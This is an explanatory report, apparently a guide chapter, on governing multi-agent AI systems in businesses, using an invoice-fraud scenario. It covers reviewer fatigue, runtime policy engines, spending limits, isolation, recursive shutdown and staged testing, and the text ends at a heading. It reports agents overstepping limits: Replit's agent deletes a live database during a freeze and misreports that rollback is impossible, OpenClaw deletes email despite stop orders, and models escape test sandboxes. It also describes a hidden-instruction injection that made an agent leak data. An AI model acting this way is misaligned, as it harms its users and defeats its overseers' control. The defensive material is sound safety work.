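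Asking people for approval less often doesn't guarantee that they read each request more carefully. Yan let another group of participants set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put most decisions off until later. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for people who reviewed everything, yet they blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach. Perhaps they assumed that their rules had already screened out the worst requests, though the study can't confirm this.

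### Testing the reviewers

Approval rates can't distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one if nearly all requests are safe. A better measure is how many fake requests reviewers refuse when the company plants them in the ordinary queue. A fake request might be a payment to changed bank details with no record of a call to confirm the change. The company makes sure that no money can move if somebody approves it.

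If reviewers refuse 17 out of 20 planted faulty requests, the estimated detection rate is 85%, with a 95% interval from about 62% to 97%. Twenty a month is enough to reveal a serious problem but not to track small changes. A team that reviews 60 requests an hour sees about 9,600 in a month of 20 eight-hour days, and the planted ones add about 20 minutes of reading. Planted requests should stay rare, because reviewers who expect an error in every batch will read more carefully than usual. The test also covers only mistakes that somebody thought to plant. Reid and colleagues suggest replaying past near misses as well, and comparing reviewers' decisions under normal load with a slower assessment of the same cases.

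Reid and colleagues also recommend a limit on each reviewer's workload. When requests exceed it, the company slows the work, pauses low-priority agents or adds reviewers. With two reviewers for the 40 agents, the company would have to pause 14 agents to bring the load below 40 requests an hour, and some invoices would be late. The delay is justified because the reviewers would otherwise keep up by reading less.

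Other remedies aim to keep the reviewers capable. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents gradually weakens the skills that supervision requires. They recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and reviewers who don't benefit from approving. They also suggest that a reviewer record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. In the invoice case, she would look up the supplier's usual account first, and the new one would then stand out. All of this takes working time, which reduces the savings that led the company to use agents.

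Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers' reading times, refusals and missed errors is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. The measures are also subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. For example, a reviewer whose boss tracks reading time can leave a request open without reading it. The data will probably be more reliable if reviewers who miss a planted error get a break or a smaller workload instead of a reprimand.

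### Is review a form of governance?

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that human approval is only one step a policy can call for, and that the policy itself governs agents by setting when to ask for approval, what to show the reviewer and what her approval allows. They add that review alone can't keep up with many agents and may come after a rule has already been broken. An attacker can also lead an agent to the reviewer through a series of steps that each look innocent.

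The invoice case supports most of this. Whoever designed the reviewer's screen had in effect decided that she wouldn't learn about the email. The supplier's entry had also changed before the request reached her, so refusing it would have stopped this payment but left the wrong account in place for the next one.

A company still needs a human reviewer. Kaptein and colleagues accept that someone who sees the whole execution path can exercise judgement that no policy can replicate. A policy covers the situations its designers thought of, but an experienced clerk may notice that a message sent on a Sunday comes from a supplier who never writes on Sundays. The company also needs someone with the authority to stop the work and explain the decision afterwards.

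The law also treats some decisions as automated even when a person clicks to approve them. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, covers automated decisions with significant effects on people. Under the draft, human involvement is meaningful only if a trained person with authority to change the outcome considers the relevant data before each decision takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough, and neither is having designed the system. As an example of involvement that isn't meaningful, ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who rejects a candidate with a click because of a low automated score. These rules would rarely apply to a supplier's invoice, but they could easily apply to a personnel agent's decisions. Where they apply, a company without enough reviewers to consider every decision has to hire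 more, or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards the law requires.

Kaptein and colleagues are right about the order in which to design controls. Ordinary software can reliably check whether anybody has called the supplier, so there is little sense in asking a tired reviewer to notice a missing call. The reviewer's time is better spent on cases the software can't settle, such as a supplier who confirms the new account over the phone but has never heard of the invoice.

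## Under what conditions was the behaviour allowed?

The company has to decide when someone must call the supplier, and what the agents may do without a call, before software can check whether the call was made. The approval itself should state these conditions.

### What an approval covers

The head of accounts payable's rule on unconfirmed bank details is one part of such an approval. The whole might look like this:

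```
Purpose:        Pay invoices from approved suppliers
Data:           Invoices, supplier records, suppliers' emails. No personnel data
Applications:   Email (read), supplier records (read, edit), finance (pay)
Limits:         $10,000 per payment. No payment to unconfirmed bank details
Period:         November 2, 2026 to April 30, 2027
Configuration:  Assistant 3.1, supplier-records agent 1.4, payments agent 2.0,
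                each with its listed model version, instructions and tools
Links:          Assistant to both other agents.
                Supplier-records agent to payments agent, through supplier entries
Approved by:    Head of accounts payable
```

Ordinary software can enforce the approved applications, limits and period. The purpose is harder to enforce, because an agent can use the right data and the right application for the wrong reason, but stating the purpose helps a person decide whether a new use needs a new approval. The configuration and the links tie the approval to the arrangement the company tested. If either changes, the test results may no longer apply.

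### Changes that should cancel an approval

Kaptein and colleagues suggest that a company store a cryptographic hash of each agent's definition when it registers the agent. A hash is a short string computed from the definition, and it changes if anything in the definition changes. The software recomputes the hash at the start of each task, and a mismatch means the agent isn't the one the company approved. Any revision to the instructions or tools therefore requires a new registration.

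A hash of the agent's definition changes when someone edits an instruction or adds a tool, but the definition may identify a model on a vendor's computers only by name. If the vendor changes the model and keeps the name, the hash stays the same. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that ordinary change control won't catch this either, because a vendor's release isn't a change event inside the company. It proposes suspending the agent until it passes validation again, with no waivers for some tiers of agent.

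A company can often avoid the disruption of suspending the payments agent at every release by requesting a fixed version of the model and testing the next one alongside it. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), written for industrial control systems, recommends fixing the version, logging it with every decision and replaying recorded cases at each update. Fixing the version only postpones the problem, since vendors retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, according to *AI Assurance* (2026).

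A model's behaviour may also change while its name stays the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test in which Claude Sonnet 4 produced a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspected a silent change in the vendor's infrastructure, but random variation between runs could also explain a single failure. A company that sees such a failure in its own logs will have the same difficulty identifying the cause.

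When a company does test an update, average accuracy is the wrong thing to look at. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that updates can raise average accuracy and still break individual cases that used to work, and no single signal predicted which ones. The company therefore has to replay its own cases. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic for comparing the results:

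```
D = Pr[ g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x) ]
```

`x` is a request, and `g_old(x)` and `g_new(x)` are the outcomes the old and new versions give it, such as pay, hold or refuse. Suppose the company replays 400 old invoices and six outcomes change, so `D` is 1.5%. Five invoices go from "pay" to "hold", which is a nuisance, but the sixth goes from "hold" to "pay", and someone needs to review it before the update goes live. Calculating `D` is useful mainly because it produces this list of six. `D` misses changes within the same outcome, such as a payment that still goes out but to a different account, so the company has to compare the details too.

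New links are easier to overlook than new models. Suppose the sales department gets an agent that corrects suppliers' addresses, and its permission to edit addresses also lets it edit bank details. The three approved agents haven't changed, so their hashes still match, but there is now another way to redirect a payment. The supplier-records application is the best place to detect this, because it has to grant the new permission. It could notify the head of accounts payable whenever another account gains the right to edit bank details.

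If every small change cancelled the approval, people would soon sign renewals without reading them. A reasonable compromise is to cancel only when a change could let the agents do something new:

| Change | Effect on the approval |
|---|---|
| The vendor updates or retires a model | Lapses for the new version until the replayed cases pass |
| Somebody edits an agent's instructions | Lapses until the company retests the whole path |
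| An agent gains a tool or permission | Lapses |
| Another agent gains access to a record that the path relies on | Lapses |
| The company lowers the payment limit | Stays valid |
| An approved supplier sends its first invoice | Stays valid |

An approval can also lapse while agents are working. Reid and colleagues want permission changes to interrupt long-running chains of agents rather than take effect only at the next task. The finance application can do this for payments by checking that the approval is still valid each time an agent tries to release money.

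### What ordinary access rules miss

Even a valid and detailed approval can fail to prevent harm if the software checks each action separately. For example, an agent may reasonably be allowed to read a customer database and to send email, but reading the database and then emailing an outsider could leak data. An access rule can either remove one of these permissions, which also stops legitimate work, or keep both, which leaves the leak possible.

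*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) sorts rules by the information they need, and the invoice case has an example of each kind:

- The $10,000 limit needs only the proposed payment.
- A ban on paying to an account taken from an unconfirmed email needs earlier events.
- A requirement that somebody called within the past 30 days needs earlier events and their times.
- A rule against acting on emails that look forged needs a judgement about what the text means.

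Ordinary permissions handle the first kind. Software can check the next two exactly if it has a record of what happened earlier. A person or a model has to judge the last, and either may be wrong.

*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) reports this limit in a deployed business application. The application's permission checks caught most of the unsafe actions that a language model attempted. They missed two changes to the wrong record, because the user had permission to make such a change and the request was correctly formed. The paper's remedy was to have the user pick the right record and confirm the change.

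### A policy that takes the path into account

Kaptein and colleagues give the most general account of rules that depend on earlier steps. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Kaptein and Khan have a commercial interest in the approach because they work for Kyvvu, whose software the paper describes as its reference implementation.

They write an execution path as `P = (s_1, s_2, …, s_n)`. Each step has a type `τ`, an input `d_in` and an output `d_out`. A step can be a call to a language model, whose output may vary, a call to a tool or application, or a delegation to another agent, which then has a path of its own. A policy is a function that runs before each new step:

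```
π_j(A, P_i, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]
```

The result is the probability that the proposed step would violate policy number `j`. The inputs are as follows:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| `A` | The agent's identity and registered details | The payments agent, its owner and its purpose |
| `P_i` | The steps the agent has completed so far | It received the invoice and read the supplier's entry |
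| `s*` | The proposed action, with type `τ*` and input `d*_in` but no output yet | Pay $8,400 to the account ending 4417 |
| `Σ` | Shared facts about what all the company's agents have done | The account changed on November 30, and nobody has called |

A policy has to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result. An auditor can then rerun the policy on the logged inputs and confirm why the software let a payment through. An agent that judges other agents doesn't qualify as a policy, so Kaptein and colleagues treat its judgement as one more step on the path.

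Access control is the special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action:

```
π_access(A, P_i, s*, Σ) = 0 if τ* is in Allowed(A), otherwise 1
```

The path, the input and the shared facts don't affect the result. The $10,000 limit also uses the amount in `d*_in`, but it still ignores everything that happened earlier.

Instructions in a prompt don't serve this function. Telling an agent never to pay unconfirmed accounts makes such payments less likely, but if the agent proposes one anyway, the prompt can't stop it. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) told an agent not to leak data, then gave it a document with hidden instructions to send secret plans to an outsider. The agent sent them in all five trials. It ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now dated model. A current model would probably resist more often, but without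 a check outside the model, nothing would block the leak when it failed to resist.

### From one check to the company's total risk

Several policies may apply to the same action. Kaptein and colleagues combine their results into one score for the step:

```
v_i = 1 − (1 − π_1)(1 − π_2) … (1 − π_n)
```

If one policy returns 0.1 and another returns 0.2, the score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. The score is meant to be the probability that the action violates at least one policy, but this is correct only if the violations are independent.

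A decision function, `δ`, then turns the score into an outcome. The software can let the action pass, block it and end the task, or steer the agent. For example, it can pause for human approval or give the agent a hint about the rule. Steering adds a step to the path, so the same policy may return a lower score the next time.

The score of a task's last step, `v_T`, feeds into a goal for the whole company:

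```
maximise    E[ total u over all tasks of all active agents ]
subject to  E[ total v_T over the same tasks ] ≤ B
```

`E` means the expected value, `u` is how useful a completed task is, and `B` is the company's risk budget. A budget of 0.1 means the company accepts an expected 0.1 violating tasks at any moment. With 1,000 tasks running, that allows an average `v_T` of 0.0001. Including `u` matters because a company could otherwise meet any budget by blocking everything.

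One weakness is that the budget counts only the score of the last step, `v_T`. Suppose a payment scores 0.4 and `δ` lets it pass, and the agent then finishes by writing "paid" in the invoice file, which scores 0. `v_T` is then 0, so the risky payment doesn't count against the budget. Kaptein and colleagues reason that every score already reflects the whole path, but several of their example policies return a violation only when the proposed action is itself risky, such as sending data outside the company. A company that used this scheme should carry forward the highest score on the path. It would also need separate limits on money, because the basic budget counts an $84 mistake and an $8,400 mistake equally.

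### The information barrier

Kaptein and colleagues' clearest example comes from a financial firm, where an information barrier keeps staff who advise on confidential deals apart from staff who trade. The firm has an advisory agent and a trading agent, and each may use its own side's data. With a policy in place, a task might go like this:

1. The advisory agent asks to read a file about a pending takeover. The policy returns 0, and the software records in `Σ` that this agent now holds deal data.
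2. The advisory agent proposes to send the trading agent a question about the target company's shares.
3. The policy finds the deal tag in `Σ` and a request that crosses the barrier, so it returns 1.
4. The software blocks the request before the trading agent receives it.

Ordinary permissions would allow the request, since the advisory agent may read the file and delegate work. In this simple version, the advisory agent's own path would be enough to detect the problem. `Σ` becomes necessary when the information arrives indirectly. If a research agent reads the file and sends the advisory agent a summary, the advisory agent's path contains the summary but not the deal file, so the tag has to be passed along with the summary. Kaptein and colleagues think a delegated task should pass back at least such tags, but they leave open what else it should pass back.

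The policy's result also depends on timing. Kyvvu's software updates `Σ` with a short lag and, according to the paper, may miss violations when many agents act at once. If the question goes out before the deal tag arrives, the policy returns 0.

### What three applications have to share

In the invoice case, the static rule allows the $8,400 payment, and the payments agent's own path also looks normal, because the email is on the assistant's path and the changed entry is on the supplier-records agent's. A useful check needs facts from all three applications and the phone log:

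```
Email:             Message 5521 came from outside the company
Supplier records:  S-118 account changed to one ending 4417 on November 30
                   Source: message 5521. Phone number on file since 2024
Finance:           INV-2071, $8,400, proposed account ending 4417
Phone log:         No call to S-118 since November 30
```

A path rule can now return 1, and `δ` can hold the payment instead of ending the task. An accounts clerk calls the supplier on the number that was on file before the change, because a forged email could include a forged phone number. If the supplier confirms the account, the call goes into `Σ`, the policy runs again and returns 0, and the payment goes out. If the supplier doesn't recognise the new account, the company doesn't send the payment and somebody restores the old entry.

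Company policy requires a call after any change of bank details, whether the change came from an email, a letter or a typing error. To decide whether to hold a payment, the software therefore needs only the time of the change and a record of any later call about the same account. Knowing the source of the change helps an investigator and might justify a faster response.

An "unconfirmed" label in the supplier's entry is therefore a simpler design, as long as the supplier-records application sets it at every change and clears it only when somebody records a call. Refusing to pay accounts with that label is close to an ordinary access rule, because the relevant history is now a field in the supplier's record. Kaptein and colleagues similarly note that most policies need only a few facts, updated as the agent works, rather than its full path. *ActGov* (2026) also reduces an agent's history to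 a fixed set of records before it allows or denies an action. A company probably doesn't need a general policy engine to fix this one payment process. An engine makes more sense for a company with dozens of such rules across many applications.

### Following the data

Some rules depend on where data came from, which a single field cannot record. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels data by who may read it and how much the company trusts it. The labels follow the data through each step. When an agent combines trusted and untrusted data, the system treats the result as untrusted and can block it from triggering an important action.

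This stops a lot of useful work if applied crudely. Once the assistant has read one email from outside, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, including a correct payment. FIDES reduces the problem by storing untrusted data in a variable that the main model can pass along without reading. If the agent needs information from the data, a separate model with no tools extracts it in a fixed format. In the invoice example, the new account number could stay in such a variable until somebody confirms it by phoning the supplier, which would give the company a reason to trust it.

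Palumbo and colleagues' system, FORGE, records messages, tool calls and results as a graph, with an arrow from each event to the later events it may have influenced. A rule can follow the arrows backwards from a proposed action, even across several agents. FORGE assumes that a model's output depends on everything in its context, so if the assistant has read 40 emails, the graph links the new account to all 40. This assumption is safe for blocking actions, but less helpful for finding out which email contained the account number.

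### How well such checks work

Researchers have tested several of these designs, though mostly on tasks unlike paying invoices. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets a company write rules with a trigger, a condition and a response, such as "before a transfer, if the recipient isn't family, ask the user". *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), developed at Barclays, tracks whether events happen in the required order. In its example, a bank transfer counts as a violation if no manager approves it within 60 seconds.

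| System and test | Violations | Task success | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec (Wang and colleagues), household robots | Completed hazardous tasks fell to 0% in all ten categories | Safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% | 1 to 3 milliseconds to evaluate a rule's conditions |
| MI9 (Wang and colleagues), 1,033 synthetic scenarios | Detected 99.8%, blocked 57.8% of attempts | Not measured | No figure in the main results |
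| FORGE (Palumbo and colleagues), attacks through hidden instructions | Successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9% | Fell from 83.7% to 62.5% | Average run rose from 5.9 to 7.7 seconds |
| FIDES's policy, run in FORGE (Palumbo and colleagues), same attacks | Fell from 14.1% to 0.6% | Fell from 83.7% to 33.2% | Rose from 5.9 to 10.2 seconds |
| FORGE (Palumbo and colleagues), five agents researching drug safety | Unauthorised database requests fell from 40 to 0 | All 15 answers correct with and without it | Rose from 59 to 67 seconds |
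| Bounded autonomy (Sohail and Haider), business application | No unsafe actions in 25 trials | Rose from 17 to 23 of 25 tasks | 13 to 18 times faster than working by hand, with or without the safeguards |

Readers can't rank the systems from these rows because the tests differ so much. MI9's figures are the least informative for a company. One language model wrote the scenarios and another judged the results. MI9 detected 99.8% of violations but blocked 57.8% of attempts, and that gap matters a great deal when the violation is a payment. MI9 also tracks each agent's sequence of actions separately, so a rule that begins with the assistant's email and ends with the payments agent's transfer doesn't fit neatly into any one sequence.

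The two middle rows on hidden instructions show how much the wording of a rule matters. Both policies stopped nearly all attacks, but Palumbo and colleagues' policy let agents complete almost twice as many ordinary tasks as FIDES's. FIDES's policy refused important actions once untrusted material was in the agent's context. Palumbo and colleagues' policy checked whether the user had requested the particular action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. However, Palumbo and colleagues were comparing their policy with a rival's, and they ran both in their own system. In Costa and colleagues' own test, FIDES stopped every attack and completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent under the same kind of enforcement.

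Blocking doesn't always reduce task success. In simulated airline customer service, FORGE raised success from 74.7% to 81.5%, averaged over three models, although one of them did slightly worse. After a refusal, FORGE gives the agent feedback it can use to correct its mistake. Sohail and Haider saw the same effect. Part of the airline gain may reflect the scoring, since these tasks require agents to follow the airline's rules.

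The drug-safety test is the closest to the invoice case, because several agents had to follow the same rule. Each needed a supervisor's approval before it queried a government database. With FORGE running, agents still tried to skip the approval 40 times, and the software blocked them until they got it. This is encouraging, but the test covered one rule and three questions, and it didn't include a record that one agent changes and another later relies on.

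### Scores that aren't probabilities

The risk budget only makes sense if a policy's results are real probabilities. Among actions that score 0.7, about 70% should turn out to be violations. Kaptein and colleagues call achieving this the central open problem, and Kyvvu's software currently treats the scores as indications of severity. One of their example policies shows how easily severity can be confused with probability. When an agent sends data outside the company, the policy divides the highest sensitivity level the agent has accessed by the maximum level. If that level is three out of four, the action scores 0.75, even if the recipient is the company's own lawyer and there is no violation.

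Checking small probabilities takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 payments of some type are violations, a company would need to examine about 3,000 of them and find no violations. For now it makes more sense to use policies that return only 0 or 1, as most of Kaptein and colleagues' examples do, and to do without the budget. The company then knows how often agents tried to break its written rules, but it learns nothing about harmful combinations that no rule covers.

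### Steps nobody recorded

A path rule depends on a complete record of the path. FORGE covers only the actions that pass through the points where its developers attached it. The attacks that still succeeded worked through the agent's final written reply, which FORGE didn't check. An agent that can run code may also bypass the check by calling an application directly. A person may change a supplier's entry by hand, which a log of agents' actions won't include.

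How the software treats missing facts therefore matters. Consider two versions of the invoice rule:

```
Block the payment if the account has changed and nobody has called.
Allow the payment only if somebody has confirmed this account.
```

If a change never reaches the shared record, a rule that blocks payments only when the record shows a change will release the money. A rule that requires confirmation in the record before releasing a payment will hold it, which is clearly safer. Kaptein and colleagues apply the same principle to outages, and want agents to stop if the policy software goes down wherever the company has to guarantee compliance.

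MI9 takes the opposite approach to events that arrive too late. It risks missing an occasional violation to avoid stopping legitimate work by mistake, which may suit a low-stakes process but is a poor choice for large payments.

The facts also have to come from a source the agents can't edit. A refusal such as "no call on record" helps an honest clerk, but an agent can also learn from it which fact to enter to get the payment through. The phone log should therefore come from the phone system or the person who made the call, and the assistant shouldn't be able to write to it.

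### Rules that conflict or block too much

Rules can conflict. One rule might require the company to pay an invoice within 30 days, while another holds the payment until a supplier who doesn't respond confirms an account. In FORGE, a rule that denies an action overrides one that allows it. This is safe, but the invoice may stay unpaid until the supplier complains, so the process owner has to decide what happens next. Palumbo and colleagues note that software can find some contradictions before the rules take effect.

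Conflicts can also arise when the software combines many low scores. If 20 policies each return 0.05, the combined score is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and the software may block an action that no single policy would have blocked. If all 20 scores come from the same unusual feature, the true probability could be as low as 5%.

Badly written rules also cause needless blocking. When Wang, Poskitt and Sun had OpenAI's o1 write rules for household robots, it turned a requirement about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, so a robot couldn't water a plant. Other rules were too narrow and protected only the files named in the examples. A person who knows the work should therefore read each rule before it takes effect.

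Suppose the company pays 1,000 invoices a month, all of which arrive by email, and 30 involve changed bank details. A rule against any payment influenced by outside email would stop all 1,000, and staff would soon find a way around it. A rule against paying unconfirmed accounts would stop only the 30, and confirming them by phone at five minutes a call would take two and a half hours a month.

Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new policy without enforcement, so that it only logs what it would have blocked. After a month, the head of accounts payable could check the log to see how many of the payments were fine. The trial shows how much work a rule would interrupt, but it doesn't stop bad payments in the meantime. For a rule as clear as the one about calling suppliers, it is probably better to enforce it from the start and accept a few late invoices.

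## Which safeguards limit the damage, and how are they tested?

Runtime policy checks will let some bad payments through because a relevant fact wasn't recorded or nobody wrote a rule to cover the case. A company therefore also needs safeguards that limit the damage even when nothing has detected the mistake. These include limits on spending and speed, isolation, delays before an action becomes final, caps on the number of agents, and a reliable way to stop them all.

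### Fifty payments of $8,400

Suppose a bug marks every new bank account as confirmed, and a thief emails new bank details for fifty suppliers. The payments agent then pays fifty invoices of $8,400 each. Every payment is under the $10,000 limit, so nothing stops them, and the company loses $420,000.

A limit of $25,000 a day on all payments by agents would have prevented most of this loss. The first two payments, totaling $16,800, would have gone through. The third would have brought the total to $25,200, so the software would have refused it and the other 47.

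This works only if payments from every agent, through every application, count towards the same total. Suppose the company runs three copies of the payments agent, and each copy can pay through either the finance application or the expenses application. If each copy has a separate $25,000 limit in each application, two payments get through under each of the six limits, and the company loses $100,800. Both applications therefore need to check one running total, kept outside the agents, and reserve each amount against it before releasing the payment. A cruder method is to have the agents pay from a separate bank account with no overdraft, which receives $25,000 each morning. This works even if the software that counts the payments fails.

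The limit also has to allow ordinary business. A company that pays 1,000 invoices a month probably can't keep the total under $25,000 a day, but it could apply the limit only to the 30 or so paid to recently changed accounts. If those arrive at random over 20 working days and each is for $8,400, three or more will arrive on about one day in five. Any after the second would have to wait until the next day or get a person's approval, which seems tolerable.

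But a daily limit resets every morning, so a thief who takes only two payments a day never reaches it and has $336,000 after 20 working days. The limit gives the company time to notice the theft, so someone has to watch for it, for example by following up quickly when a supplier complains about an unpaid invoice. A monthly limit would help too.

Rate limits also reduce the damage agents can do through actions that don't involve money, such as deleting files or sending emails. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks.

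### Isolation and delay

Isolation restricts what an agent can reach. The assistant that reads outside email could run in an environment with no connection to the finance application and put its payment requests in a queue for the payments agent. An attacker who took over the assistant could still submit a false request, but couldn't use the finance application directly. The Five Eyes guidance also recommends keeping high-risk agents in separate domains and preventing agents from writing to the logs.

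Isolation can fail. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists several models that got out of closed test environments in the summer of 2026. Two OpenAI models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 used an internet connection its testers had accidentally left open. An agent that pays invoices has less reason to look for a flaw than a model in a hacking exercise, but companies can also leave connections open by accident.

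Isolating an agent also doesn't prevent damage when people act on its advice. Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, describes a series of outages on Amazon's retail website in March 2026. Amazon said only one of them directly involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

Companies can also stage changes, so that the agent prepares a change and the software applies it later. Outgoing emails could wait ten minutes, payments until four o'clock, and new bank details until the next day. Anyone who spots a mistake in the meantime can cancel the change with little disruption. A company can also stage a large change in portions, for instance by checking the agent's corrections to 20 suppliers' addresses before letting it correct the other 2,000.

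A delay is useful only if someone can notice the mistake before it ends. When a supplier's bank details change, the real supplier is most likely to notice. Automatically texting the phone number on file before the change would therefore be a much more useful way to spend the delay than leaving the change in a queue that nobody reads.

### Agents that outlive their orchestrator

Suppose an orchestrator has started 12 sub-agents, each handling one overdue invoice. An employee notices a wrong payment and closes the orchestrator. Her screen stops showing activity, but the sub-agents may still be sending emails and requesting payments with nobody supervising them.

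Reid and colleagues suggest recursive shutdown, in which an orchestrator that receives a stop signal passes it on to its sub-agents. An orchestrator that has crashed can't pass on the signal, so they also suggest limiting how long each agent can run. For example, the orchestrator could give each sub-agent permission to run for ten minutes at a time and keep renewing it. If the orchestrator stops for any reason, all the sub-agents stop within ten minutes. A shorter period would limit the damage further, but a brief network fault would be more likely to interrupt healthy work.

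The company should also be able to stop the agents without their cooperation. It can suspend their logins in each application, so that an agent that is still running can't change anything there. It also has to hold any pending actions the agents have already submitted, because a payment scheduled for four o'clock will go out even if every agent stops at noon. PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT outages, lists user cancellation among the design requirements for its own multi-agent system.

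With a cap on the number of agents, there are fewer to stop if something goes wrong. Anthropic's research system once started 50 sub-agents to answer a question that needed only a handful, according to Goryachev. The cap has to cover the whole task rather than each agent. If each agent may start five others, one orchestrator can lead to 155 sub-agents in three generations (5 + 25 + 125) without any agent exceeding its limit.

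### What a company can undo

A single database can usually group changes so that all of them happen or none do. Companies rarely have this option across email, supplier records and finance software, so they have to undo each step separately.

| Step | How to reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changes the supplier's entry | Restore the old entry | Payments that used the wrong entry in the meantime |
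| The agent sends an email | Send a correction | The recipient may already have acted on the first email |
| The agent pays $8,400 | Ask the bank and the recipient to return it | The loss, if the recipient refuses or has moved the money |
| The agent marks the invoice as paid | Mark it as unpaid | Reports that already include the payment |

A correction or a refund is a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. The order of these actions matters because the payments agent may pay the thief again if somebody marks the invoice as unpaid while the agents are still running and the wrong account is still on file. The company should stop the agents and ask the bank to recall the money straight away, then restore the supplier's entry, and only then mark the invoice as unpaid.

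Compensating actions can also cause damage. If an agent sends a refund and the confirmation gets lost, it may send the refund again. A unique number on each refund lets the finance application recognise the repeat and ignore it.

Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can't reverse an action on its own once the action has bound another organisation. The same is true when the action affects other people. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list while booking gym classes and couldn't reverse the change. SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, uses about 20 agents and found that one had offered free tickets to its annual conference without anyone's approval. A company in that position can honour the offer or withdraw it, but both options have drawbacks.

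Restoring a whole backup can also remove good work. Replit, which sells an AI coding agent, says in its documentation that restoring a database backup switches the database to the older data. Customers need help from Replit's support staff to get the newer data back. If a company restored last night's backup of its supplier records to remove one wrong account, it would also lose today's correct edits. Restoring only that entry is better, if the records show which one the agent changed.

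### The Replit database

SaaStr had already had a much more serious problem with Replit's own agent. In July 2025, the agent deleted a live database while SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was using it to build an application. SaaStr reported losing 1,206 executives' records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a freeze, which Fortune (2025) describes as a measure meant to prevent any changes to live systems, and SaaStr counted eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters.

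The main missing safeguard was isolation. SaaStr hadn't realised that the development version of the application used the same database as the live one. When some queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands, which reached the live data. The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and SaaStr writes that Replit's design provided no way to enforce one.

The agent wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered his data, as Vanlightly recounts. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes. After an incident like this, a company should rely on recovery instructions that its staff have tested in advance, not on the agent that caused the damage.

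Replit announced changes within 72 hours. The agent would work on a separate development database by default, and users would get a planning mode in which it could discuss changes but not make them. SaaStr thought separate databases would have prevented the deletion, but that Replit still couldn't truly enforce a freeze. Replit's current documentation describes separate databases for the published application and for development.

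### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to". According to her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent began deleting emails and continued while she sent three messages from her phone telling it to stop. She then ran to the computer hosting the agent and shut the agent down there, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026).

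Goldman (2026) reports that Yue had tried the same arrangement on a small test inbox for weeks. Her real inbox was so large that it filled the model's context. The software then compacted the context by replacing older text with a shorter version, and her instruction to wait was lost.

Several ordinary safeguards would have helped. With a login that could only read email, the agent could have suggested deletions but not made any. A limit of 20 deletions an hour would have kept the loss small. Yue also needed a way to cut off the agent's mailbox access from her phone, because her stop messages went to the agent itself and worked only if it obeyed them. Her restrictions existed only as text, and they failed even though she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

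Goldman writes that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, but Windows Central says it deleted a large part. One command in Yue's screenshot moved older emails to the trash, so she may have been able to restore some of them.

Both incidents show how much damage a single agent can do when its limits are only instructions, and adding more agents doesn't remove that weakness. They can't show how errors pass between agents, because each involved only one. Yue had to reach only one machine to stop the agent, whereas an orchestrator's sub-agents may be running on several vendors' servers.

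### Why agents that pass alone can fail together

More testing might not have helped Yue unless she had used a mailbox as large as her real one. A company that uses several agents also has to test them together. Suppose it tests the three agents in the invoice case separately. The assistant copies bank details accurately from an email, the supplier-records agent saves them accurately, and the payments agent pays the account on file. All three pass, because each test checks only what one agent does with its own input.

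To test the whole system, testers would email it new bank details for a supplier and check whether the system pays out any money before somebody calls the supplier. The original system would fail this test.

Such a test needs all the agents, connected as they will be in use. Reid and colleagues recommend starting in a closed environment with few agents and few permitted actions, then making the tests more realistic as confidence in the safeguards grows. For the invoice agents, the stages might be:

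1. The agents use copies of the applications and a fake bank.
2. The agents process real invoices, but staff make the payments.
3. The agents pay ten well-known suppliers, up to $500 a day in total.
4. The agents pay all suppliers, under the $25,000 limit.

The Five Eyes agencies recommend a similar gradual approach, and want companies to reduce the agents' access again if failures appear.

### Faults on purpose

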